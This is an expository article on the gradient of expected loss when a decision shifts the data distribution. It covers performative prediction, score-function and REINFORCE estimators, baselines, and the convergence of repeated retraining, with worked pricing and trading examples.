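# The gradient of an expected loss when the decision changes the data

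## How a decision can change the data it is judged on

Much of statistics, machine learning and operations research consists of choosing numbers that make an average loss small. The numbers may be a model's weights or a shop's prices, and the average is over data such as emails or customers. The usual way to improve the choice is to compute how the average loss changes with each number, then adjust the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

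A decision often changes the data it is judged on. For example, customers buy less at a higher price, and spammers rewrite their messages to get past a new filter. The slope of the average loss then has a second part, absent when the data stay fixed, which depends on how the probability of each data point changes with the decision. Usually nobody knows how these probabilities change, and many researchers study ways to estimate the second part or do without it.

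### Losses, averages and slopes

A loss function ℓ(z; θ) assigns a number to each pair of a data point z and a decision θ, with larger numbers for worse results. The decision θ is a vector of d numbers. For a spam filter, z could be an email with its correct label, θ the filter's weights, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the filter's estimate gets further from the label.

One email matters little. What the operator wants low is the expected loss, the average over all the data points that could turn up, each weighted by how likely it is. For continuous data the weights come from a density p(z), a curve whose area over any interval is the probability that z falls there. The expected loss is then an integral:

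E[ℓ(z; θ)] = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p(z) dz

People rarely compute this integral exactly and instead draw n data points from p and average their losses. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) explain in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* why this average is a good enough estimate. Its expected value equals the integral, and it converges to the integral as n grows. Computing it requires samples from p but no formula for p.

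The gradient of a function, written ∇_θ, is the vector of its d slopes, one for each component of θ. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent repeatedly moves the other way, from θ to θ − η∇_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], where η is a small step size. If p does not involve θ, then under mild smoothness conditions the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients of the individual losses, so we can estimate it from the same sample without knowing the density.

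Everything in the last paragraph assumes that p does not depend on θ. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe a fixed data distribution as the conventional assumption of machine learning. Operations researchers make this assumption too. In *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, Pantuso and Hewitt (2025) call it a fundamental assumption of the standard two-stage planning problem, in which one decision is made before the uncertain quantities are known and another after.

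### Prices and spam

A shop sells one good at a price θ between 0 and 5. Mean demand is 10 − 2θ units a day, but the shopkeeper does not know this. At a price of 2, the shop sells 6 units a day and takes in 12. If the shopkeeper assumes it would sell 6 units at any price, predicted revenue is 6θ, and the best price appears to be 5, with revenue of 30. But at a price of 5, nobody buys anything. The best price is 2.5, which brings in 12.5, so revenue at the original price was already within 4 per cent of the maximum.

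Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, study a version of this with five goods, where the mean demand for each falls linearly with its price. They also build a synthetic spam problem in which each email has one numerical feature. The filter multiplies the feature by a weight and adds a constant to get a probability of spam. Ordinary users don't change their emails in response to the filter. Spammers shift the average value of their feature in the direction that lowers this probability, by an amount proportional to the weight. One would expect this response from spammers who weigh the benefit of getting through against a penalty that rises with the square of the alteration. A filter fitted to last month's spam will therefore face different spam once it is in use, and the size of the change depends on the filter.

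This can happen without anyone trying to game the model. Fybish and Susnjak give two hospital cases. A prediction that a patient will probably die can lead clinicians to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. A prediction that a discharged patient is likely to return can trigger follow-up care that prevents the return, so the prediction turns out wrong. In both cases, the model's prediction affects the outcomes that the hospital later records.

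### The distribution map and the risk

Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data when θ is in use, and let p_θ(z) be its density. The distribution map is the rule that takes each θ to D(θ). To deploy θ is to put it into use and collect data from D(θ).

The definition doesn't specify how the decision changes the data, so it covers shoppers, spammers and patients alike. But it simplifies. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the environment always reacts to θ as if it were the first model ever deployed, whereas real spammers remember the last filter. In realistic settings, the data also rarely shift because of the decision alone, so *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds an outside source of change, with a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the relative strength of the two causes.

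The risk of a decision is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

R(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z drawn from D(θ), which equals ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz

Here θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the density. The decoupled risk R(θ1, θ2) separates the two by taking the average loss of θ1 on data generated under θ2, so R(θ) = R(θ, θ). If the shop's loss is minus its revenue, the shopkeeper expected R(5, 2) = −30 from the price change but got R(5, 5) = 0.

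For a current decision θ and a candidate θ′, one can always write

R(θ′) = R(θ′, θ) + [R(θ′, θ′) − R(θ′, θ)]

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, interpret this identity as describing two ways to achieve a low loss. Learning lowers the first term by fitting current conditions, while steering lowers the bracketed term by moving the population to where the loss is smaller. Steering is not necessarily benign, because a platform can lower its loss by pushing people's consumption towards whatever suits the platform.

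The same split also separates what is easy to estimate from what is hard. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) builds its method on the fact that the loss function is often known even when the population's response is not. When the loss is known, one sample from D(θ) is enough to estimate R(θ′, θ) for any number of candidates θ′. Estimating the bracketed term requires data from other deployments, or an assumption that replaces those data.

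### Two things one might call a solution

A stable point is a decision that is best for the data it brings about, with that data held fixed. The decision θ_S is stable if no θ′ gives R(θ′, θ_S) < R(θ_S, θ_S). Someone who deploys θ_S, collects fresh data and refits has no reason to change the decision. An optimal point θ_O minimises R(θ), which includes the effect of the decision on the data.

By definition, R(θ_O) ≤ R(θ_S), but neither optimality nor stability implies the other. In the shop, the only stable price is 5, which earns nothing. At any lower price there is some demand, and a higher price looks better on that data. At 5 there is no demand, so every price appears to earn nothing and the shopkeeper has no reason to change it.

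People still care about stable points, partly because they can recognise one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a test in which one collects data under the current decision, finds the decision with the lowest loss on that data, and checks whether the current decision does as well. No comparable test exists for an optimal point, because data collected under the current decision do not, in general, show how another decision would perform once deployed. Showing that a point is optimal therefore requires knowledge of the distribution map for other decisions.

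### An example small enough to solve

Izzo and colleagues use a one-dimensional problem in which all of this can be computed by hand. For one choice of parameters, the loss is θz, z is normally distributed with mean 2θ + 1 and variance 1, and θ must lie between −1 and 1.

For example, θ could be the quantity a large trader buys and z the price per unit. Buying pushes the price up, and selling, which is a negative θ, pushes it down. The loss is what the trader pays.

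Since θ1 is a constant once chosen, the average of θ1·z is θ1 times the mean of z:

R(θ1, θ2) = θ1(2θ2 + 1)

Setting both arguments to θ gives the risk, R(θ) = 2θ² + θ. Its slope is 4θ + 1, which is zero at θ = −0.25. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is the minimum, and the risk there is 2(0.0625) − 0.25 = −0.125.

To find the stable point, we hold θ2 fixed, which makes R(θ1, θ2) a straight line in θ1 with slope 2θ2 + 1. If the slope is positive, the loss is lowest at θ1 = −1, but the data produced by −1 give a slope of −1, a contradiction. If the slope is negative, the loss is lowest at θ1 = 1, but the data produced by 1 give a slope of 3, also a contradiction. The slope must therefore be zero, so θ2 = −0.5. Every θ1 then has the same average loss, so −0.5 is as good as any and counts as stable. Its risk is 2(0.25) − 0.5 = 0.

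| Deployed θ | Mean of the data | Risk R(θ) | Decision that looks best on that data |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 (stable) | 0 | 0 | all tie |
| −0.25 (optimal) | 0.5 | −0.125 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 |

At the optimal point the trader sells a quarter of a unit at a mean price of 0.5 and earns 0.125. At the stable point the trader sells twice as much, which drives the mean price to zero, and earns nothing. On the data produced by the optimal point, however, −1 appears to have an average loss of −0.5, four times as good as the optimal point's own −0.125. Deploying −1 changes the data and gives a risk of 1.

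These results do not depend on the variance, because the loss is linear in z. The variance does affect any estimate made from samples.

### Why deployments are the main cost

In the example, someone who knew that the mean changes linearly with the decision could nearly determine its response from two deployments, because two points fix a line and more data from each deployment reduces the sampling noise. Without that knowledge, no amount of data from two decisions determines the response to a third. More data and more deployments are therefore different resources, and deployments are usually scarcer.

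Farina and Perdomo (2026) write in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year, because of the organisational effort of putting one into production. Izzo and colleagues also measure efficiency by the number of deployments, but note that many systems are regularly updated every few days. Even that allows only a hundred or so deployments a year, which is very few if θ has thousands of components and each has to be tried separately.

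The exception is a setting where someone understands the response well enough to simulate it. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that one can then run any number of rounds without affecting the real world.

### Where the problem comes from, and under which names

Economists worried about this long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that changed the outcome and so invalidated the forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast equals the outcome it causes. The idea of a stable point derives from that argument.

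In simulation, the same mathematics is called sensitivity analysis, the study of how an average changes with the parameters of the distribution it is taken over. Mohamed and colleagues trace five decades of such work in queues, supply chains, finance and reinforcement learning. An analyst who has written the simulator has a large advantage over the shopkeeper, because the simulator's code defines the distribution.

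Operations researchers call uncertainty endogenous, or decision-dependent, when a decision affects it. Pantuso and Hewitt trace one of the first approaches to a 1990 paper by Georg Pflug on random processes whose transition probabilities depend on the decision. They also cite a distinction from Vikas Goel and Ignacio Grossmann (2006) between decisions that affect only when the uncertainty is resolved and decisions that change the probabilities themselves. An oil company makes the first kind when it drills and learns the size of a reservoir. Only the second kind adds a term to the gradient.

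Computer scientists first studied the problem in special cases. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists several, including strategic classification, in which people alter their features to get a better result from a classifier. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt set out the general framework in "Performative Prediction" (2020), which introduced the distribution map and the contrast between stable and optimal points. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I apologise" does something rather than describing it.

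Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, took up the framework almost immediately, under a name closer to the optimisation literature. They remark that older work in stochastic programming relies on structural assumptions about how decisions affect the distribution. The 2020 framework assumes much less, mainly that similar decisions lead to similar data.

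The notation varies because the subject has so many origins. In machine learning, R(θ) is usually called the "performative risk". Du and colleagues write x for the decision, as do Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, but Mohamed and colleagues use x for the data. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao also call a stable point an "equilibrium". Izzo and colleagues write d for the dimension of the data and p for that of the decision. The order of the arguments in the decoupled risk is the most likely source of mistakes. Du and colleagues and Izzo and colleagues put the decision that enters the loss first, as above, whereas *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) starts with the decision that produces the data. In the running example, swapping the arguments turns θ1(2θ2 + 1) into θ2(2θ1 + 1), and the slope in the first argument then measures the response of the data instead of the change in the loss.

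## The gradient and its log-density term

Because the decision θ enters both the loss and the density, the product rule gives two terms for the gradient of the risk R(θ). The first is the gradient that ordinary training uses, and the second contains the derivative of the log-density with respect to θ.

### Deriving the gradient

We start from the risk as an integral:

R(θ) = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz

Moving the derivative inside the integral, which is legitimate only under conditions given further down, and applying the product rule gives

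∇R(θ) = ∫ ∇_θ ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) dz + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇_θ p_θ(z) dz

The integral on the left is an average over data from D(θ), so we can estimate it from a sample. We can't estimate the integral on the right this way in its current form, because ∇_θ p_θ(z) is negative for some z and positive for others, and so is not a density we can sample from.

A standard identity fixes this. The derivative of a logarithm is ∇_θ log p_θ(z) = ∇_θ p_θ(z) / p_θ(z), and so, wherever the density is positive,

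∇_θ p_θ(z) = p_θ(z) ∇_θ log p_θ(z)

Substituting this brings the density back as a weight:

∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇_θ p_θ(z) dz = ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇_θ log p_θ(z) p_θ(z) dz = E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇_θ log p_θ(z)]

The full gradient is therefore

∇R(θ) = E[∇_θ ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇_θ log p_θ(z)]

where z comes from D(θ) in both averages. The direct term, E[∇_θ ℓ(z; θ)], treats the data distribution as fixed. The distribution term, E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇_θ log p_θ(z)], comes from the change in the data. In the notation of the decoupled risk R(θ1, θ2), the direct term is the slope in θ1 and the distribution term is the slope in θ2, both taken at θ1 = θ2 = θ. Izzo and colleagues split the gradient this way, as do Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*. For discrete data, sums replace the integrals and probabilities replace the densities.

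Both terms are averages over the same data, so we could estimate the whole gradient from a single deployment if we could evaluate ∇_θ log p_θ(z) at the observed points. We usually cannot, because the density is unknown.

The shop shows the formula at work. Suppose that daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, with the same mean of 10 − 2θ as before. At a price of 2, mean sales are 6 and the loss is −2z. The direct term is −6, since with sales held fixed each extra unit of price would bring in 6 more. For a Poisson count, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is z/6 − 1. The mean falls by 2 for each unit of price, so the derivative with respect to price is −2(z/6 − 1), or 2 − z/3. The distribution term is then

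E[−2z(2 − z/3)] = −4E[z] + (2/3)E[z²] = −24 + 28 = 4

using E[z²] = 6 + 6² = 42. The sum is −2. Differentiating the risk −θ(10 − 2θ) directly gives 4θ − 10, which is also −2 at a price of 2. Raising the price still helps, but only a third as much as the direct term suggests.

### The score and the data score

Statisticians call ∇_θ log p_θ(z) the score. It gives the relative rate at which a data point becomes more or less likely as the decision changes. A score of 3 means that raising θ by 0.01 makes data near that point about 3 per cent more common. In the shop, a day with 3 sales has a score of 1 and a day with 12 sales has a score of −2, because a higher price makes quiet days more frequent and busy days rarer. The distribution term multiplies the score at each point by the loss there and averages the products.

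The data score, ∇_z log p_θ(z), has a similar name but is the derivative of the log-density with respect to the data point z, with the decision θ held fixed. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps, rely on the data score, and papers about them usually call it "the score". It has as many components as z, whereas the score used here has as many as θ, so the two can differ in length.

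In the running example z is normal with mean 2θ + 1 and variance 1, so

log p_θ(z) = −(z − 2θ − 1)²/2 + constant

The score is 2(z − 2θ − 1) and the data score is −(z − 2θ − 1). Each is a fixed multiple of the other here because the decision shifts the normal distribution without changing its shape. This relation is special to shifts. If θ instead set the standard deviation of a normal distribution with mean zero, the score would be z²/θ³ − 1/θ and the data score −z/θ², so at z = 0 the data score would be zero while the score would be −1/θ. Learning the data score from one deployment gives the shape of the density under that θ, which in general does not determine how the density changes with θ.

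### Why the score averages to zero

Under the same conditions that allow the derivative inside the integral, the average score is zero at every θ:

E[∇_θ log p_θ(z)] = ∫ p_θ(z) ∇_θ log p_θ(z) dz = ∫ ∇_θ p_θ(z) dz = ∇_θ ∫ p_θ(z) dz = ∇_θ 1 = 0

Total probability is always 1, so if some data points become more likely, others must become less likely by the same total amount.

It follows that one may subtract a constant b from the loss in the distribution term without changing its average:

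E[(ℓ(z; θ) − b) ∇_θ log p_θ(z)] = E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇_θ log p_θ(z)] − b · 0

This constant, called the baseline, may depend on θ but not on the data point whose log-density gradient it multiplies. Hamaguchi and colleagues set it to the expected loss. Estimating the expected loss from the same n data points multiplies the estimate of the distribution term by 1 − 1/n on average, which hardly matters when n is large.

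We subtract a baseline to reduce noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose the trader in the running example must also pay a fee of 100 regardless of the trade. The fee doesn't change the gradient, but without a baseline it adds 100 to the loss that multiplies each data point's score. At θ = −0.25, this raises the variance of the distribution-term estimate from a single data point from 0.5625 to about 39,900. Subtracting the expected loss cancels the fee exactly.

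The gain can be large even without a fee. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) works out a case where the loss is half the squared distance between z and θ and the data are normal, with a mean that depends linearly on θ. If the mean equals θ and each component has variance 1, the paper's formulas give a single-sample variance of (d² + 6d + 8)/4 for each component of the distribution term. The best baseline is d/2 + 1, and it lowers the variance to that same value. With 100 components, the variance falls from 2,652 to 51. Using the expected loss, d/2, as the baseline instead gives 52.

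### The running example

With m = 2θ + 1 for the mean of the data, we can write z = m + e, where e is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is θz and its derivative with respect to θ is z, so the direct term is E[z] = 2θ + 1. The score is 2e, and the distribution term is

E[θ(m + e) · 2e] = 2θm E[e] + 2θ E[e²] = 2θ

The sum is 4θ + 1, which matches the slope of R(θ) = 2θ² + θ.

The variance of the quantity inside the average, 2θme + 2θe², measures the noise in a single sample. Since e has variance 1, e² has variance 2, and e and e² are uncorrelated, this variance is 4θ²m² + 8θ². At θ = −0.25 it is 0.0625 + 0.5 = 0.5625, so the standard deviation is 0.75, which is larger in magnitude than the term itself, −0.5. An estimate with a standard error of 0.05 takes 225 data points. Using the expected loss as the baseline removes 4θ²m² from the variance and leaves 8θ².

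| Deployed θ | Direct term | Distribution term | Slope of the risk | Variance, no baseline | Variance, expected loss as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 12 | 8 |
| −0.5 (stable) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.25 (optimal) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 44 | 8 |

The variances in the table are for the distribution term alone. The best baseline for this term can be a poor choice for the whole gradient if the same data point is used to estimate both terms. At θ = −0.25, the single-sample variance of the sum is 1.0625 with no baseline and 1.5 with the expected loss as the baseline, because the errors in the two terms partly cancel without the baseline. A baseline of 0.375 minimizes the variance, reducing it to 0.5. Estimating the terms from separate samples avoids this problem but requires more data.

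The variance also depends on the spread of the data. If z had standard deviation σ instead of 1, the distribution term would still be 2θ, but its single-sample variance without a baseline would be 4θ²m²/σ² + 8θ². At the optimal point with σ = 0.01, this variance is about 625. More predictable data produce larger scores because a small shift in a narrow density greatly changes its value at each point. In this example, the baseline completely fixes the problem.

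### The distribution term as a covariance

The covariance of two random quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Because the score averages to zero, the subtracted part vanishes, and

E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇_θ log p_θ(z)] = Cov(ℓ(z; θ), ∇_θ log p_θ(z))

When θ has several components, each has its own covariance. In the running example, the covariance is Cov(θz, 2(z − m)) = 2θ Var(z) = 2θ. *Sensitivity Analysis and the "What If" Problem in Simulation Analysis* (Arsham, Feuerverger and colleagues, 1989) uses the covariance to construct an alternative estimator, which subtracts the product of the sample averages.

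A positive covariance means raising θ makes high-loss data more common. Mohamed and colleagues point out that the absolute value of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The distribution term is therefore small if the loss hardly varies across the data, or if the density hardly changes with the decision.

The distribution term is zero when the loss and the score are uncorrelated, which can happen even if the data respond strongly to the decision. Suppose the loss is θz, where z is a price, and a larger θ makes the price more volatile without changing its mean of 1. If the price is normally distributed with standard deviation e^θ, the score is ((z − 1)/e^θ)² − 1, which takes the same value at equal distances above and below the mean. The loss is linear in the price, so it is uncorrelated with the score, and the direct term is the entire gradient. With a squared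 loss, the same change in volatility would matter.

The score must stay in the formula even though its average is zero, because it correlates with the cost and we are trying to measure that correlation. L'Ecuyer (1989), in *A Unified View of Infinitesimal Perturbation Analysis and Likelihood Ratios*, warns against replacing the score by its expectation for this reason.

### When the derivative may pass under the integral

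The derivation began by swapping a derivative and an integral. This isn't always valid, because a derivative is a limit, and the limit of an integral need not equal the integral of the limit.

L'Ecuyer gives a sufficient condition for swapping the derivative and the integral, which one can check for one component of θ at a time. In the present notation, the product ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z) must, for almost every z, be continuous in θ throughout a small neighbourhood and differentiable there except at countably many values of θ. The product's largest absolute slope over the neighbourhood, taken for each z, must also have a finite integral over z. By the mean value theorem, this slope bounds the ratio of any change in the product to the change in θ within the neighbourhood, so the dominated convergence theorem allows the swap.

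Mohamed and colleagues think these conditions usually hold in machine learning, because the common distributions are smooth functions of their parameters. This is reassuring when a programmer picks the distribution, but a population's response to a decision is not guaranteed to be smooth.

The standard counterexample is a density whose range moves. Suppose a lender sets a credit limit θ and balances are spread evenly between 0 and θ, so that p_θ(z) = 1/θ on that interval and zero outside it. Let the loss be z. The risk is θ/2 and its slope is 1/2. Inside the interval log p_θ(z) = −log θ, so the score is −1/θ, and the score formula gives

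E[z · (−1/θ)] = −(θ/2)/θ = −1/2

The sign is wrong because the formula leaves out the new balances that appear at the edge of the interval when the limit rises. It includes only the thinning of the density inside the interval, which by itself lowers the average. Differentiating an integral with a moving upper end adds the value of the integrand at that end, here θ · (1/θ) = 1, and adding this to −1/2 gives the correct 1/2. L'Ecuyer's condition fails because the density at a balance near the limit jumps between zero and 1/θ as the limit passes that balance.

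Baselines also fail in this example. The average score is −1/θ instead of zero, so the answer depends on b. The formula gives −1/2 with no baseline, 0 with the expected loss as the baseline, and the correct 1/2 with b = θ, the loss at the moving edge. A sample average of the scores that stays clearly away from zero is therefore a warning sign, if one can compute the scores.

In some problems, choosing a different z fixes this failure. L'Ecuyer considers a queue in which serving a customer takes time 2θ with probability θ and no time otherwise. If z is the service time, one of its possible values changes with θ, and the score method fails. He instead lets z indicate only whether the customer needs service. The probabilities of the two outcomes, θ and 1 − θ, change smoothly, and the duration 2θ becomes part of the loss. For one customer, the mean service time is 2θ². Its derivative is 4θ, with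 2θ from the direct term and 2θ from the distribution term.

L'Ecuyer tested this on the average time ten customers spend waiting and being served, with 100,000 simulated runs for each value of θ. At θ = 0.5 the estimated derivative was 4.49, with a 95 per cent margin of error of 0.05, and the exact value was 4.529. At θ = 0.9 the estimate was 16.61, with a margin of 0.30, and the exact value was 16.671. The repair requires knowing how each service time depends on θ, which the author of a simulation knows.

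A risk can be smooth even when the data distribution has no density. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which every data point under θ equals cθ, where c is a fixed constant. With a loss of −βθz + γθ²/2, the risk in one dimension is (γ/2 − cβ)θ², with slope (γ − 2cβ)θ. The direct term is (γ − cβ)θ. The remaining −cβθ comes from the movement of the data, but it can't be expressed using a score because there is no density to differentiate.

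Jumps in the loss cause similar trouble for the direct term. If the loss is 1 when z exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, its derivative with respect to θ is zero for almost every z, so the average derivative is zero. But moving the threshold changes the share of data above it, even with the data fixed. L'Ecuyer lists replacement ages for machine parts and reorder points for stock among the threshold decisions for which no method of this kind was available in 1989.

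Even when swapping the derivative and the expectation is valid, the resulting estimate can be useless in practice. L'Ecuyer's 1995 paper, *On the Interchange of Derivative and Expectation for Likelihood Ratio Derivative Estimators*, gives an example that satisfies the conditions for the swap, but where the estimate has infinite variance despite having the right average.

### The score-function method in simulation

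Several groups derived the formula in the 1960s. Mohamed and colleagues trace early versions to work on the design of stable nuclear reactors and to Reuven Rubinstein's research on Monte Carlo optimisation. More work followed in the 1980s from researchers who simulated queues and other systems too complicated to solve by hand. Rerunning a simulation for each small change in each parameter was slow, so they wanted to compute derivatives from the runs they already had.

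Reiman and Weiss presented their version in *Sensitivity Analysis Via Likelihood Ratios* (1986). One of their examples was the rate λ of a Poisson process, such as customers arriving at a queue. If N customers arrive by time T, the score is N/λ − T, which is the surplus of arrivals over the expected number, divided by the rate. Multiplying any performance measure by the score in each run and averaging over the runs estimates how that measure responds to the arrival rate. The journal version, *Sensitivity Analysis for Simulations via Likelihood Ratios* (1989), stresses that existing simulations need little modification.

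Rubinstein (1986), in *The score function approach for sensitivity analysis of computer simulation models*, showed how to get first and higher derivatives together from a single simulated path. Arsham and colleagues, including Rubinstein, explain that the name "score function" comes from the "efficient score" of statistics. They credit Glynn, and Reiman and Weiss, with finding the method independently.

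Glynn (1986), in *Stochastic Approximation for Monte Carlo Optimization*, used the derivative estimates to drive an optimisation algorithm, which is close to their use here. A year later, Glynn (1987), in *Likelihood Ratio Gradient Estimation*, allowed the cost to depend on the decision as well as on the random path, so both terms appear. The derivation explains the other name of the method. One fixes a reference decision θ0 and reweights its data to imitate another decision θ:

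R(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ) p_θ(z)/p_θ0(z)] with z from D(θ0)

The ratio of densities is the likelihood ratio. The average is now over a distribution that does not depend on θ, and differentiating at θ = θ0 gives the two-term gradient. Glynn recommends taking the derivative at θ0, the decision that produced the data. Otherwise, the variance of the ratio generally grows exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Even at θ0, the variance of the derivative estimate for a long-run average grows in proportion to the length of the run.

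L'Ecuyer observed that the method works on a real system as well as in simulation, provided one can observe the random quantities and knows their distribution as a function of θ.

### REINFORCE

Machine learning researchers mostly know the formula from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Williams studied neural networks whose units produce random outputs. After each trial the network receives a single number r, the reinforcement, which is high when the output was good. Each weight w then changes by

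Δw = α(r − b) ∂ log g/∂w

where α is a step size, b a baseline, and g the probability of the output that the unit actually produced, given its input and weights. Williams called the derivative of log g the "characteristic eligibility". It is the score under another name. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for this product of factors.

Williams proved that if all weights share a step size α, the average weight change equals α times the gradient of the expected reinforcement. If the step sizes differ but are all positive, the average change still points in a direction that increases expected reinforcement wherever the gradient isn't zero. The baseline must not depend on the unit's current output. A running average of past reinforcement qualifies, and Williams reports a general belief that it improves performance but notes that the paper's theory gives no basis for comparing baselines.

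If a unit outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and p is the logistic function of a weighted sum of inputs, then the eligibility of a weight is (y − p)x. Here y is the output and x is the input on that connection. The unit can compute this itself because it makes the random choice. The environment determines how much reinforcement an output produces, and Williams assumes that this rule stays the same when the weights change.

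The same separation holds over many steps. In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) observes a state, picks an action at random according to its policy, and moves to a new state. The probability of a whole sequence is a product of action probabilities, which depend on θ, and transition probabilities, which do not. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes every transition probability. The agent can therefore compute the score exactly without knowing how its environment works. A shopkeeper who sets a price can't compute the score without knowing how customers respond, because their probabilities of buying depend on θ and so stay in the score.

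## What happens when the term is left out

A shopkeeper who can't compute the score can still compute the direct term, and many operators use only that term. They collect fresh data, improve the decision as if it didn't affect the data, deploy the new decision, and repeat. Depending on the problem, the decisions may settle near the best one, settle at the worst one, or never settle.

### Two kinds of retraining

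Perdomo and colleagues, in the 2020 paper that introduced the distribution map, analyse two versions of this routine. Repeated risk minimisation refits completely in every round:

θ_{t+1} = the θ′ that minimises R(θ′, θ_t)

Repeated gradient descent takes one step along the direct term instead:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η E[∇_θ ℓ(z; θ_t)], with z drawn from D(θ_t)

If a step leaves the allowed range, the operator moves to the nearest allowed point. Both versions use the slope of the decoupled risk in its first argument and ignore the slope in its second. With a convex loss, they can stop only at a stable point.

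In the running example, suppose the trader starts at θ = 0. The mean price is 1, so the best refit is to sell as much as possible, θ = −1. This drives the mean price to −1, and the best refit to those data is to buy as much as possible, θ = 1. Buying raises the mean price to 3, and the next refit goes back to θ = −1. The trader alternates forever between risks of 1 and 3, although not trading would have a risk of 0.

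Gradient steps behave better, converging to the stable point, −0.5. With η = 0.1, each step replaces θ by θ − 0.1(2θ + 1), which reduces the distance to that point by a fifth. Starting from 0, the trader comes within 0.01 of the optimal point on the third step, where the risk is −0.1249. Later steps move θ past the optimal point towards the stable point, and the risk rises back towards its starting value of 0.

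The steps settle because a larger θ raises the mean price, which raises the direct term and pushes θ back down. If buying lowered the price instead, so that the mean was 1 − 2θ, there would be a stable point at 0.5, but the steps would move away from it until they reached an end of the range.

### When retraining converges

The standard guarantee uses three constants:

- γ, the strong convexity of the loss. The slope of the loss in θ rises by at least γ for each unit of θ.
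- β, the smoothness. The same slope changes by at most β when the data point moves by one unit.
- ε, the sensitivity. Moving the decision by a distance Δ moves the data distribution by at most εΔ. The measure here is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and each refit multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. Suppose two operators deploy decisions a distance Δ apart. Their data differ by at most εΔ, so at any given θ the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεΔ. Each operator refits to the point where the slope is zero. Since the slope rises by at least γ per unit of θ, their new decisions are at most βεΔ/γ apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated refitting converges to the same point from any starting decision.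 At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to that point at least a thousandfold.

The 2020 paper's β also limits how fast the slope can change with θ. This second limit is necessary for gradient steps but not in the argument for full refitting.

The trader's loss is linear in θ, so γ = 0 and there is no guarantee that repeated refitting converges. This would be true even if the data responded less strongly to θ. Perdomo and colleagues give an almost identical example, with a linear loss and every data point at εθ, in which refits jump between the two ends of the allowed range of θ however small ε is.

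Curvature can make the refits converge. Suppose the trader also pays a cost of 2θ², so that γ = 4, with β = 1 and ε = 2. The ratio εβ/γ is then 0.5. Each refit gives −(2θ + 1)/4, so the sequence starting from 0 is −0.25, −0.125, −0.1875 and so on, converging to −1/6. With a cost of only θ², γ is 2 and the ratio is 1, and the refits alternate between 0 and −0.5 forever.

Gradient steps have the same threshold. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) proved that small enough steps converge whenever ε < γ/β, and that beyond this threshold, no choice of step sizes converges for some problems.

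They also counted deployments separately from data points. If the operator redeploys after every data point, the mean squared error after k deployments falls in proportion to 1/k, the usual rate for fixed data. If the operator instead takes many steps between deployments, the error can fall as any chosen power of 1/k, provided that the number of data points per deployment grows slightly faster than the same power of k. In their experiments, redeploying after every data point generally did better when the data responded weakly to the decision, while taking many steps between deployments did better when the data responded strongly.

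Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2024) proved in *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions* that, for finding a stable point, the running average of the gradient steps without the term has the smallest possible error in the limit of many samples. Methods that try to learn how the data respond can't achieve a smaller error without stronger assumptions. In the trader's problem with the 2θ² cost, the paper's formula gives a standard error of about 0.0017 after 10,000 steps with one data point each.

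### Abrupt and strong responses

The sensitivity condition fails wherever somebody acts on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. They cite evidence from Wisconsin that the actual chance of graduating jumps at the threshold.

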